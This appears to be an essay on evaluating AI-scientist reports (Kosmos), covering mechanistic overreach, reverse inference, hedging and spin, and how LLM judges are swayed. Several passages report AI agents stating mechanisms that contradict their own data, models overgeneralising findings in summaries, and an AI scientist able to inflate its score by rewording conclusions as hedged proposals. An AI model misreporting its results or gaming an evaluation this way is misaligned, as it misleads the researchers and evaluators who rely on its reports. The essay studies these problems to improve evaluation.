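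Forcing experts to choose hides the same uncertainty. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. Two experts who are equally torn over the four claims could produce scores of 47% and 68% just because one refutes when in doubt and the other supports. When Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to rate toxic comments, the model that looked best under the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for such ambiguity. Extra context won't necessarily help, since an expert with all the information may still find both verdicts reasonable.

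The range accounts only for the Unsure answers. Including the uncertainty from having just 19 claims would widen it to roughly 27% to 85% by Wilson's method. A range is also useless if judges abstain too often. In the tests of claims against the literature, a system called OpenScholar answered UNCERTAIN to 98% of the claims about atomic nuclei, so a range for it would cover nearly the whole scale.

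For a Kosmos-style evaluation, the best procedure probably combines all three: let experts answer Unsure and state what is missing, give them any of that information the report contains, and publish the range along with the final score. Mitchener and colleagues presumably still have their experts' first answers, so they could calculate the range for their 19 interpretations without asking anyone to judge again.

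## When does a claim about mechanism go beyond the results?

Mechanistic overreach is asserting how or why an effect arises when the results show only that it occurs. A judge can often find a missing sample size in the full report, but evidence for a mechanism is usually missing there too, because the experiment never measured the process the claim describes.

### From a difference to a purpose

Suppose the AI scientist also looked at pulse in the randomised blood-pressure trial, and it averaged 76 beats a minute in the drug group and 70 in the control group. The AI scientist could draw five increasingly ambitious conclusions.

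| Step | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Pulse was 6 beats a minute faster in the drug group | The measurements |
| Association | People like these tend to have a faster pulse if they take the drug | Enough people to make chance an unlikely explanation, and ideally a second sample |
| Cause | The drug raises the pulse | Random assignment, or good reasons to exclude other differences between the groups |
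| Mechanism | The drug relaxes the arteries, nerve endings sense the fall in pressure, and the heart speeds up | Measurements of the steps in between, and an experiment that blocks one of them |
| Purpose | The heart speeds up to keep the pressure from falling too far | Evidence that the faster pulse does this, and that the reflex exists because it does |

Each conclusion could be false even if the ones above it are true. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the trial supports the first three, because it assigned patients to the drug at random. But it gives no reason to prefer the mechanism in the table to a simpler one, in which the drug stimulates the heart directly. Researchers could test which is right by blocking the nerves that carry the pressure signal and seeing whether the drug still raises the pulse.

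Showing that a process has a benefit isn't enough to show that the benefit is its purpose. The sound of a beating heart helps doctors diagnose disease, but hearts don't beat in order to make it. Biologists usually want evidence that animals without the process do worse, and that natural selection preserved it for that reason. In its claim about membrane fats, Kosmos went almost directly from a difference to a purpose. People do this too. Mitchener and colleagues found that in Alzheimer's disease, genes for the scaffolding around cells were less active in neurons with tangles of the protein tau. They suggested "a possible adaptation to tau accumulation", but the decline could simply be damage.

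### When readers take an association for a cause

In *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026), the difference between an association and a cause comes down to two questions about a drug. One asks what blood pressure $Y$ to expect in patients who take dose $x$. The other asks what to expect if doctors *give* them dose $x$:

$$P(Y \mid X = x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X = x))$$

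The answers can differ when patients choose for themselves, as in the second version of the blood-pressure trial.

A model that fits the data well may still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure and fitted several regressions to the data. The best-fitting regression included a variable affected by hidden causes of both dose and pressure, and it predicted that a higher dose would *raise* the pressure.

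Medical researchers often blur the two questions in their wording. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals, none of them randomised trials. Two reviewers independently picked out the sentence in each abstract that linked the exposure (such as a drug or a diet) to the outcome, and rated how strongly it implied that the exposure caused the outcome. A third reviewer made the final rating after seeing both reviews. The causal implication was strong in 18.7% of abstracts, moderate in 33.2%, weak in 34.2% and absent in 13.8%.

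The most common linking word was "associate", which appeared in 45.7% of abstracts. More than half of the reviewers thought "association" carried at least some causal implication. In 44.5% of articles, the recommendations for action implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence did. An AI scientist would do the same if it wrote, after the trial in which patients chose for themselves, "Taking the drug was associated with lower blood pressure, so doctors should prescribe it." The association is reported accurately, but the advice makes sense only if the drug lowers blood pressure. A judge should therefore treat the advice as a causal claim, whatever verb comes before it.

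These ratings measure what the wording implied, not whether the evidence justified it. Haber and colleagues call it a common but inaccurate belief that only randomised trials can establish a cause, so strongly causal wording isn't necessarily a mistake. Inconsistent wording is harder to excuse. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 60 studies published in *The BMJ*. *Watch your language*, a study of the same problem in veterinary research, reports that 20% of those 60 studies switched between causal and non-causal language.

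### Does a cause need a mechanism?

The table of steps puts mechanism after cause, but some philosophers think that establishing a cause already requires evidence of a mechanism. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that causal claims in the health sciences normally need evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. A correlation may come from a hidden common cause, and evidence of a mechanism makes this less likely. A mechanism alone isn't enough, because other processes may cancel its effect.

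Critics such as Jeremy Howick and Alex Broadbent think this requirement is too strict. Much of the argument concerns Ignaz Semmelweis, who cut deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna maternity clinic in the 1840s by making doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime. He had no mechanism his colleagues found convincing, and many rejected his conclusion. One can take their rejection as an example of how doctors decide what causes what, or as a mistake that led to deaths.

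Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, they gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. In a later randomised trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo.

The disagreement shrinks if Russo and Williamson require only evidence that *some* mechanism exists. A good randomised trial arguably provides that, since a drug can't change blood pressure without some chain of events in between. But neither side's position justifies a claim about mechanism that goes beyond the results. Russo and Williamson would require more evidence before authors claim a cause, while their critics would let authors claim one without naming a mechanism.

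Another Kosmos finding illustrates the critics' point. Kosmos used genetic variants to test whether the protein SOD2 protects the heart from scarring. People inherit variants by chance, so comparing carriers with non-carriers works somewhat like a randomised trial. Higher SOD2 levels were associated with less scarring, and Mitchener and colleagues got nearly the same estimate from their own analysis. Kosmos also proposed that one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds to the gene's messenger RNA, but current databases list no predicted binding site there. The genetic evidence that SOD2 protects the heart does not depend on this mechanism.

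### Nucleotide levels and the salvage pathway

Kosmos inferred increased salvage in the cooled mice from lower levels of precursors and higher levels of finished nucleotides. Those levels are amounts, but a pathway's activity is a rate, which biochemists call a flux.

Let $N$ be the amount of a nucleotide, $v$ the amount that cells make per minute, and $k$ the fraction that they use up or break down per minute. The amount stops changing when production equals removal:

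$$v = kN, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{v}{k}$$

A higher level can therefore come from faster production or slower removal, as these invented numbers show.

| | Made per minute | Fraction removed per minute | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 10 | 0.100 | 100 |
| Cooled, and production speeds up | 12 | 0.100 | 120 |
| Cooled, and everything slows down | 9 | 0.075 | 120 |

The level rises by 20% in both cooled cases, even though production goes up in one and down in the other. The case where production goes down is quite plausible, since these mice were cold and their metabolism had slowed.

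Slower breakdown of nucleotides could also explain the fall in precursors. For example, salvage makes the nucleotide CMP from cytidine, but cytidine is also produced when CMP breaks down. If cooling slowed that breakdown, CMP would accumulate and cytidine would become scarcer, which is the pattern Kosmos found.

Kosmos ruled out synthesis from scratch because it found no strong correlation with the raw materials, but this was a weak test. If Kosmos used only the six cooled mice, only a correlation above 0.81 would have been significant. An active pathway can also use up its raw materials, so their levels may fall as its output rises.

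Mitchener and colleagues concede that the lack of flux data limits the conclusion about synthesis from scratch. It equally limits any conclusion about salvage, yet they describe the cooled state as "selective engagement" of energy-efficient pathways, notably salvage. They also stress that Kosmos reached the same mechanistic conclusion as the researchers who ran the experiment. The two sets of estimates for the top 15 substances were almost identical ($R^2$ = 0.998), so Kosmos reproduced the analysis well. But both sets came from the same data, so their agreement is not independent evidence that salvage increased.

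Researchers could measure the flux by giving mice a precursor labelled with a heavy isotope and tracking how quickly the label appears in finished nucleotides. To show that salvage *protects* the brain, they would also need to block salvage in cooled mice and see whether the protection disappears. The original experiment showed that the protection depends on cooling, since mice kept warm didn't benefit, but cooling changes much more than salvage.

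### Gene expression and the "eat-me" signal

Kosmos also studied neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first brain regions where tau builds up in Alzheimer's disease. In healthy cells, proteins called flippases help keep the lipid phosphatidylserine on the inner side of the membrane. On the outer side, the lipid acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, immune cells that engulf debris and damaged cells in the brain.

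The data were RNA levels, which indicate how active a gene is (its expression), in cell nuclei from mice aged 6 to 28 months. In the entorhinal neurons, expression of the flippase gene *Atp10a* and nine related genes fell with age. In microglia, expression of genes for engulfing cells rose. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons expose more phosphatidylserine and that microglia then remove those neurons.

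| Link in the proposed chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Flippase genes become less active in ageing neurons | RNA measurements |
| The neurons contain less flippase protein | None |
| The remaining flippases move less lipid inwards | None |
| More phosphatidylserine appears on the outer side | None |
| Genes for engulfing cells become more active in microglia | RNA measurements |
| Microglia engulf the neurons | None |

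A chain of plausible links can still be improbable as a whole. If each of the four unmeasured links had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be $0.8^4$, or about 41%.

There are also specific reasons to doubt some of the links. Naito and colleagues reported in 2015 that human ATP10A moves phosphatidylcholine but not phosphatidylserine, so the gene that prompted this reasoning may have little to do with the signal. Other flippases do move phosphatidylserine, but its position also depends on scramblases, proteins that let lipids cross the membrane in both directions.

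Mitchener and colleagues also had their data-analysis agent check Kosmos's claim. The agent ran five times each on the original data, another group's mouse data, and human data that included early Alzheimer's disease. It supported the claim in 14 of the 15 runs. Repeating the analysis on one dataset can expose a coding mistake, but it doesn't increase the sample size. The claim included the words "implying increased surface 'eat-me' signals", which none of the runs could test because they all analysed RNA.

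The new datasets strengthen the association. Flippase expression also declined in the other group's mice, though by less, and in human entorhinal neurons, but not in a region that the disease reaches later. These results don't show that losing flippases harms neurons, because neurons that are already sick may make less flippase RNA. Yet Mitchener and colleagues write that the discovery "establishes a novel mechanism" for the neurons' vulnerability, which is a stronger claim than Kosmos's "implying".

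### Reasoning backwards from an effect

The salvage and flippase claims both infer a cause from an effect. More salvage could produce this pattern of nucleotides, and the pattern appeared, so Kosmos concluded that salvage had increased. Neuroscientists call this "reverse inference" when it is used to interpret brain imaging. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes the reasoning: a brain area was active during a task; in earlier studies, the same area was active when people used a particular mental process; therefore, the task involves that process.

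Researchers compared rats suckling their pups with rats on cocaine. An area linked to reward was more active during suckling, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if reward activates that area, more activity there doesn't prove that suckling is more rewarding, because something else could have caused it.

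It is still some evidence of rain, and Poldrack worked out how much evidence a typical reverse inference provides. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, which is known for its role in language.

| | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so activity is about 2.3 times as probable if the task involves language:

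$$\frac{166/869}{199/2353} \approx 2.3$$

This likelihood ratio would raise a 50% belief that the task involves language to only 69%. The ratio was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide at the same spot and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide, presumably because a larger region takes part in more processes. Nucleotide levels have the same weakness, since many processes can change them. Judging the claim about salvage requires knowing how often this pattern appears without extra salvage, and Kosmos's results don't include an estimate of that.

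Poldrack wanted neuroscientists to keep using reverse inference and thought that other evidence could strengthen it. He cited a study of moral judgement that combined brain scans with response times. But *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a later critique of that line of research, argues that its imaging evidence still has the same problem because the brain areas involved serve many functions. Rejecting all reverse inference would also go too far. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, itself a brain-imaging study, calls the conclusion that it should all be rejected "overly pessimistic and unwarranted".

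### Correct results with wrong explanations

Nobody yet knows whether Kosmos's two mechanisms are right. Researchers can check a proposed mechanism in a simulation because they know how the simulation produces its data. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) used a simulated detector buried in ice. Charged particles crossing the ice give off light, and AI agents had to find out whether the arrival times of this light could distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives. The share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first is one measure that works. This share is higher for muons because they travel in a straight line and send a sharp burst of light towards the detector.

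Eulig counted an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's result held up in the conditions it cited but its explanation contradicted its own data or claimed to apply more widely than the evidence allowed. This happened in four of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. (The abstract on the conference website gives four of eight. The full paper treats the remaining episode as an ordinary failure, because the agent claimed near-complete separation where its own data showed almost none.)

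Three of the Claude episodes involved the same mistake. The agents divided each event's total time range into parts and measured the share of photons in the first 20 to 25% of it. At a distance of 10 metres, electrons scored higher. The agents explained that electrons produce a compact shower of particles and therefore a sharper initial burst, but the burst itself is sharper for muons:

| Measure at 10 metres | Muons | Electrons |
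|---|---|---|
| Share of photons in the first 20–25% of the event | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share within a nanosecond of the first photon | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Electrons scored higher on the agents' measure because they produced about eight times as many photons. With so many photons, a few usually arrive very late, which lengthens the event and leaves most of the light in its first quarter. The difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, as an agent with the right explanation could have predicted.

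In the other four cases the contradiction was already in a table the agent had produced, so a judge with that table could have caught it without new analysis. For example, one Gemini agent predicted that arrival times would always be more spread out for electrons, while its own figures showed the opposite at 20 and 25 metres. Eulig proposes routinely deriving a prediction from the stated mechanism for a condition the agent didn't use as evidence, then comparing it with data. A failed prediction is a reason to doubt the mechanism, though passing the check doesn't prove it. Checking the three cases with the wrong time window required computing the better measure from the simulated events.

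Together the two checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes. One person classified the episodes, which all used the same simulation. The study shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

A proposed mechanism can predict new data correctly and still be wrong. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built Synthetic Universes, a benchmark in which an agent has to find the law behind observations from a simulated world. In some worlds, the law is a slightly altered version of a familiar one. For instance, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. Chauhan tested separately whether the agent's law predicted unseen data and whether it matched the real law.

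| Altered law | Runs | Predicted well | Found the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gravity | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Spring | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three others | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 8 | 5 |

In the drag world, resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6. One agent's analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, but the agent chose the familiar power of 1 because it was simpler. Its law still passed both prediction tests, with errors of about 2% and 8% on the benchmark's scale, below the 10% limit. Moving objects slow down under either law, so their paths end up similar. With gravity, by contrast, agents usually found the right power but predicted badly, perhaps because small errors add up over several orbits.

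Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and only two of the completed runs used unaltered laws, so the results can't show whether familiarity misled the agents. But the drag runs still show that good predictions are weak evidence for a mechanism when a rival law would give nearly the same predictions.

### What a proposed mechanism needs

A judge who rejected every unobserved mechanism would reject a lot of good science. In 1628 William Harvey argued that blood circulates, which meant it had to pass from the arteries to the veins through connections nobody had seen. Marcello Malpighi saw them under a microscope in 1661. Poldrack similarly defends reverse inference as a way to discover ideas worth testing. The flippase proposal is useful in this sense because it gives researchers something definite to look for.

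Harvey also argued against the main rival theory, which held that the body continually made new blood from food and used it up. He estimated that the heart pumped far more blood than food could supply. This suggests a compromise in which authors may propose a mechanism if they label it as a proposal, name a rival and say what would decide between them. Van Aalst and colleagues recommend something close to this for mathematical models in biology. The cases above are a good test of this compromise.

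**The label** is easy to add and easy to lose. In presenting the flippase results, Mitchener and colleagues call Kosmos's idea "a plausible mechanism". In their introduction, Kosmos has "identified" the mechanism. A judge who sees only the labelled sentence would miss the stronger claim, which more people will read. (Whether a hedged verb is enough of a label is a separate question.)

**The rival mechanism** must be able to explain the results. Kosmos named and tested one alternative to salvage but left out slower breakdown, which explains the pattern at least as well. Henson (2006), in a companion piece to Poldrack's article, recommends using brain imaging to choose between theories that predict different patterns of activity. This is better than looking for results that fit one theory, but *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes that both theories may be wrong,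 as in van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem.

Restoring flippase activity in ageing neurons would test the flippase idea better than staining them for phosphatidylserine on their outer surface. Dying cells expose phosphatidylserine whatever is killing them, so a positive stain would also fit the rival explanation that the neurons were already sick. If Kosmos is right, restoring flippase activity should mean that fewer neurons expose phosphatidylserine and fewer disappear. If the loss of flippases is only a symptom, restoring them shouldn't save the neurons. Collecting more of the same RNA data wouldn't help, because both explanations predict it.

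The compromise also requires the proposal to be consistent with everything the author reports. The Gemini agent's rule about electrons contradicted the agent's own table, and it would still have done so if the agent had called it a hypothesis.

With these conditions, the compromise is a good rule for authors, but it complicates scoring. "Loss of flippases may expose neurons to microglia" is a reasonable proposal from the RNA data, and an expert could fairly mark it Supported, but "Loss of flippases exposes neurons to microglia" is not a reasonable conclusion from the same data. If evaluators count both kinds of sentence in one score, an AI scientist can raise its score by rewording its conclusions as proposals, without learning anything more about mechanisms. Evaluators should therefore report separate scores for proposals and conclusions.

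## Does hedged wording rescue a claim?

The proposal about flippases is reasonable only because it includes the word "may", which linguists call a hedge. An AI scientist can add a hedge to any sentence, so a judge needs to know when one makes a claim acceptable. The Kosmos rubric has no rule about this.

### What hedges weaken

In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), the linguist Ken Hyland explains that academic authors sometimes hedge to make a statement more precise, as when a biologist writes "X may cause Y" because nobody has yet shown that it does. They also hedge to protect their reputations in case they are wrong, and to show respect for readers who might disagree. Hyland warns that it is often impossible to identify a single motive behind a particular hedge.

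Hedges are also too common for their presence to reveal much about the strength of the evidence. Hyland counted about 85 per article in 56 articles from eight disciplines. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to label articles from a range of journals and found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields. An AI scientist that imitates ordinary scientific prose will probably hedge even when its evidence is strong.

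It is more useful to ask what a hedge weakens. The table shows four possibilities, using the blood-pressure drug.

| What the hedge weakens | Example | What the author still claims |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | "The drug slightly lowers blood pressure" | The drug has an effect, though a small one |
| Certainty | "The drug may lower blood pressure" | An effect is possible |
| Scope | "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these" | The drug works in similar patients |
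| The author's commitment | "The data suggest that the drug lowers blood pressure" | The drug lowers blood pressure, but the author won't fully vouch for it |

A hedge can't repair a claim that is too strong in a way the hedge doesn't address. If a trial gives no reason to think that a drug prevents strokes, the claim that it "slightly" prevents them is also unsupported.

Hedges on commitment are easy to overrate, because a phrase like "suggest that" distances the author from the claim without making the claim less ambitious. Hyland found that scientists and engineers prefer "the data suggest" to "we believe", and one engineer told him that such formulas are a conventional way "to keep yourself out of the picture".

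Boosters do the opposite of hedges. Hyland's examples in *Stance and engagement* (2005) include "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate". In the 240 articles he analysed for *Disciplines and Discourses*, boosters were less common than hedges, at 5.8 per 1,000 words compared with 14.5. But authors have a motive to use them. One sociologist told Hyland that nobody knows the work of people who sit in the middle and use words like "suggest".

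A booster such as "clearly" raises the standard a claim must meet without adding evidence. "The drug lowers blood pressure" follows from the randomised trial (p = 0.014). "The drug clearly lowers blood pressure" is more doubtful, since chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 70 trials of a useless drug.

### Taking apart "modest yet coherent"

The membrane claim that the expert refuted begins, "This modest yet coherent shift implicates compositional remodeling". "Modest" is a hedge that marks the rise in polyunsaturated fat as small. "Coherent" is a booster that presents the rise as part of a pattern. Putting "coherent" last encourages readers to stop wondering whether the shift was big enough to matter, a question that "coherent yet modest" would have left open.

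It isn't clear what the shift was supposed to be coherent with. Several measurements could form a coherent pattern if they all changed as expected for an adaptation to cold, but the given context reports only one proportion, for one kind of phospholipid. Kosmos may have been referring to how closely the cooled mice resembled each other, but such low scatter wouldn't make any particular mechanism more likely.

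Neither adjective affects the claim about mechanism. Without them, the sentence reads "this shift implicates compositional remodeling", which is just as strong. The expert called the phrase a "caveat" but still refuted the claim.

Reading "implicates" as a hedge doesn't rescue Kosmos's claim, because even a hedged claim would need results that pointed to remodelling over turnover, and these didn't. The verb is weaker than "proves". *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* shows that a similar verb, "indicate", can be speculative or not. In "each empty cell indicates that" a program didn't run a query, the verb explains how to read a table. When biologists write that a missing protein "indicates that" some gene is necessary, they are drawing a tentative inference. "Implicates" is closer to the second use. The betaine claim, which passed, also used "indicates", so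 the choice of verb can't explain why one claim passed and the other failed.

Kosmos did hedge the end of the sentence, writing that remodelling "could help preserve membrane function". This has the opposite problem, because it is so weak that almost no result could count against it. If the cooled mice's membranes had worked badly, remodelling could still have helped a little. Even if polyunsaturated fat had fallen, Kosmos could have said that the fall "could help preserve membrane function", because oxygen easily damages these fats.

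The possibility comes from textbook biology, and the experiment added little to it, so the expert was right to find the context insufficient.

A program that only counted hedges would find "modest" and "could" in this sentence and might rate it as cautious. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes better methods, such as the one used in BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts in which annotators marked both the words that express uncertainty and the part of the sentence they apply to. The paper also treats the strength of a claim and the evidence for it as separate questions. Finding a hedge and what it covers shows only how strong the claim is, not whether the evidence supports it.

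### Two opposed rules

One possible rule is to grade the claim exactly as worded. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A hedge changes what a sentence asserts. "The drug may lower blood pressure" asserts less than "The drug lowers blood pressure".
2. Authors are responsible only for what they assert.
3. An inference is reasonable if the results support what the author asserts.

A judge should accept a hedged claim whenever the results support it as worded, even if they don't support it without the hedge. This rule treats hedges as information about the evidence, which they sometimes are. Hyland found hedges almost three times as often in research articles, where authors make new claims, as in textbooks from the same three disciplines, where most claims are already accepted.

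The opposite rule is to remove the hedges and grade the core claim. It also rests on three premises:

1. Readers remember the core claim and forget the hedge.
2. Authors often hedge for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence.
3. A judge should assess the message that readers take away.

Some evidence supports the premise about authors' motives. Marketing articles in Hyland's sample had 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 9.6 in physics articles. Weaker evidence in marketing may explain some of that difference, but some is probably due to custom.

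Both rules lead to bad verdicts in simple cases. Suppose the AI scientist ends its report on the blood-pressure trial with "The drug may improve memory." Nobody tested memory, so the results don't rule this out. A judge who grades the claim as worded and asks only whether it is compatible with the results would have to accept it, along with "The drug may improve eyesight" and countless similar claims. The rule therefore rewards hedging claims that have no evidence behind them. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) calls a similar habit "performed hesitancy" and criticizes earlier research on language models for not distinguishing it from genuine expressions of uncertainty.

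A defender of the rule could reply that the results don't *support* the claim about memory, since they give no reason to believe it. I think this is right, but it means the judge must consider whether the results are relevant to the claim at all, as well as how the claim is worded.

If the judge instead removes the hedges before checking a claim, she can end up refuting an honest one. Suppose four patients in the trial were over 80, and the two who took the drug had lower readings than the two who didn't. The AI scientist writes, "The drug may also work in people over 80, but only four took part." This is honest, and useful to anyone planning the next trial. Without the hedges, it becomes "The drug works in people over 80." Four patients can't establish that, so the judge would refute it. She would have given the same verdict if the AI scientist had left out the hedges itself, so it gains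 nothing by being honest.

The rule would also have reversed a good verdict in the Kosmos evaluation. Kosmos attributed the coupling of betaine and carnosine to temperature "rather than an effect of neuronal activation alone". The hedge "alone" rescued the claim by limiting its scope. Without it, the claim would be that activation played no part, which the experiment can't show.

### What readers take from the wording

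Research on "spin" in medicine partly answers the question of whether readers forget hedges. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) defines spin as a misrepresentation of results, intentional or not, that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show.

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had already tested the effect of spin on experts in 2014. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on the main outcome but described the treatment favourably, and rewrote each one without spin at a similar length. According to the systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, cancer researchers who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than those who read the rewritten versions. The 95% interval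 was wide, from 0.07 to 1.35. The readers of the abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they seem to have been swayed even though they noticed that something was wrong.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of the pairs, from a breast cancer trial that compared treatment A with treatment B. The rate of cancer progression was 8% lower with A, but the 95% interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The original authors concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" A. Like "modest" in Kosmos's sentence, "slightly" makes the advantage sound small but still implies that there was one. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the interval includes a progression rate up to 14% higher with A.

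The version without spin is that A "was not more effective" than B. Taken literally, this doesn't follow either, because the interval also includes a sizeable advantage for A. "The trial did not show that A was more effective" would have been accurate.

Patients are probably easier to sway than experts. Boutron and colleagues' 2019 trials tested 30 news stories about drug studies on 900 readers, most of them patients. Each reader saw one story, either in its original form or in a version without spin.

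| Type of study in the news story | Perceived benefit, with spin | Perceived benefit, without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 |

To produce the versions without spin, the researchers removed exaggerated language from 29 of the stories and added cautions to all 30. Readers evidently respond to such changes, since their ratings fell by about two points, but they don't seem to take cautions literally. The standard caution for animal and laboratory studies included the fact that less than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for use in patients. Readers of the rewritten stories about such studies still rated the chance of benefit at 5.8 out of 10.

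These experiments can't isolate the effect of hedges because the researchers also changed headlines and removed interviews, and the rewritten cancer abstract reports some outcomes that the original left out. The evidence is still enough to reject the idea that readers forget hedges, though readers may give hedges too little weight.

Some cautious-sounding phrases are a form of spin. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found phrases such as "trend" and "approaching significance" in 15 of 87 reports, and counted them as exaggeration. Suppose the gap in the blood-pressure trial had been 4.5 mmHg, with a p-value of 0.06. "Approaching significance" suggests that the p-value was falling and that a few more patients would have taken it below 0.05. But if the drug does nothing, adding 100 patients would raise the p-value almost four times out of five.

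### When language models read and rewrite hedges

Hedges can also disappear before a reader sees them. According to *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite text, earlier research found that press releases, news stories and social media posts don't faithfully preserve scientists' expressions of uncertainty.

Language models have a similar problem with scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion, which I have illustrated with the blood-pressure drug:

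| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a whole category | "76% of patients in the trial responded to the drug" | "Patients respond to the drug" |
| From past to present tense | "The drug lowered blood pressure" | "The drug lowers blood pressure" |
| From a finding to advice | "Patients on the drug had lower blood pressure" | "Doctors should prescribe the drug" |

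Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by Claude models were not significantly broader than the abstracts. In a separate test on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

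Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They also measured whether the broader conclusion was faithful to the original text, not whether it was justified. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these" is in the present tense, but it is a reasonable inference from the randomised trial.

The results still matter for AI scientists, which often summarise their own work. Kosmos, for example, stores summaries of each analysis in what Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, and uses them to plan further work and write its reports. If a summary turns "in these six mice" into "in mice", Kosmos may base its conclusions on the broader claim. An evaluator who has a language model condense a report for the judge runs the same risk.

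Wording can also mislead a language model acting as the judge. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment and asked how beneficial each treatment would be. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, while the human experts rated it 0.71 points higher. Even models that identified spin with more than 80% accuracy were swayed more than the experts.

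The effect shrank to 1.14 points when Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. The same instruction helped less in a further test on 150 abstracts from other fields. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The experiment also tested spin as a whole, so it doesn't show how much hedges alone would sway a judge. But it suggests that a judge should examine a claim's wording before deciding whether the claim is any good.

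### A combined rule

A better rule for hedged claims has the judge take three steps:

1. Find out which part of the claim the hedge applies to.
2. Write down the weakest claim that the sentence still makes.
3. Ask whether the results support that claim, and whether it says anything.

Here, a claim has content if the experiment could have produced a result that counted against it. This is a very weak form of Mayo's idea of a severe test. The table shows how the rule applies to the examples in this section.

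| Claim | Weakest claim it still makes | Result that would have counted against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug may improve memory" | An effect on memory is possible | None, because nobody tested memory | Fails |
| "The drug may also work in people over 80, but only four took part" | There is a slight reason to expect an effect in this group | Higher pressure in the two older patients who took the drug | Passes |
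| The coupling is not due to "neuronal activation alone" | Activation isn't enough to produce it | The same coupling in mice kept warm | Passes |
| A "modest yet coherent shift implicates" remodelling | The results favour remodelling over turnover as an adaptation to cold | Signs of extensive turnover, which Kosmos did not measure | Fails, because the results don't support it |
| Remodelling "could help preserve membrane function" | Some benefit is possible | Almost none | Fails |

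Kosmos could have made the last claim informative by being more specific. If it had written that extra polyunsaturated fat could keep the membranes more fluid in the cold, a fall in polyunsaturated fat would have counted against the claim. The flippase proposal is already this specific, because it would have lost its basis if neurons had kept their flippases as they aged.

It is sometimes hard to tell what a hedge applies to. In "The drug may lower blood pressure by relaxing the arteries", the author could be unsure whether the drug works at all, or only how it works. Under the combined rule, the judge should choose the weaker reading, on which both are uncertain. This gives authors the benefit of the doubt, but they can't exploit it by adding more hedges, because a claim that is weakened enough has no content. Language models may be especially poor at identifying what a hedge applies to.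 *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* mentions a 2023 study in which ChatGPT had particular trouble classifying conditional causal claims that contained hedges.

A drawback of grading the weakest reading is that many readers will come away with a stronger one. The judge could note this separately, for example by marking the betaine claim Supported and objecting to the booster "strict" in the same sentence. If she refuted every claim that a careless reader might misunderstand, she would again be ignoring hedges.

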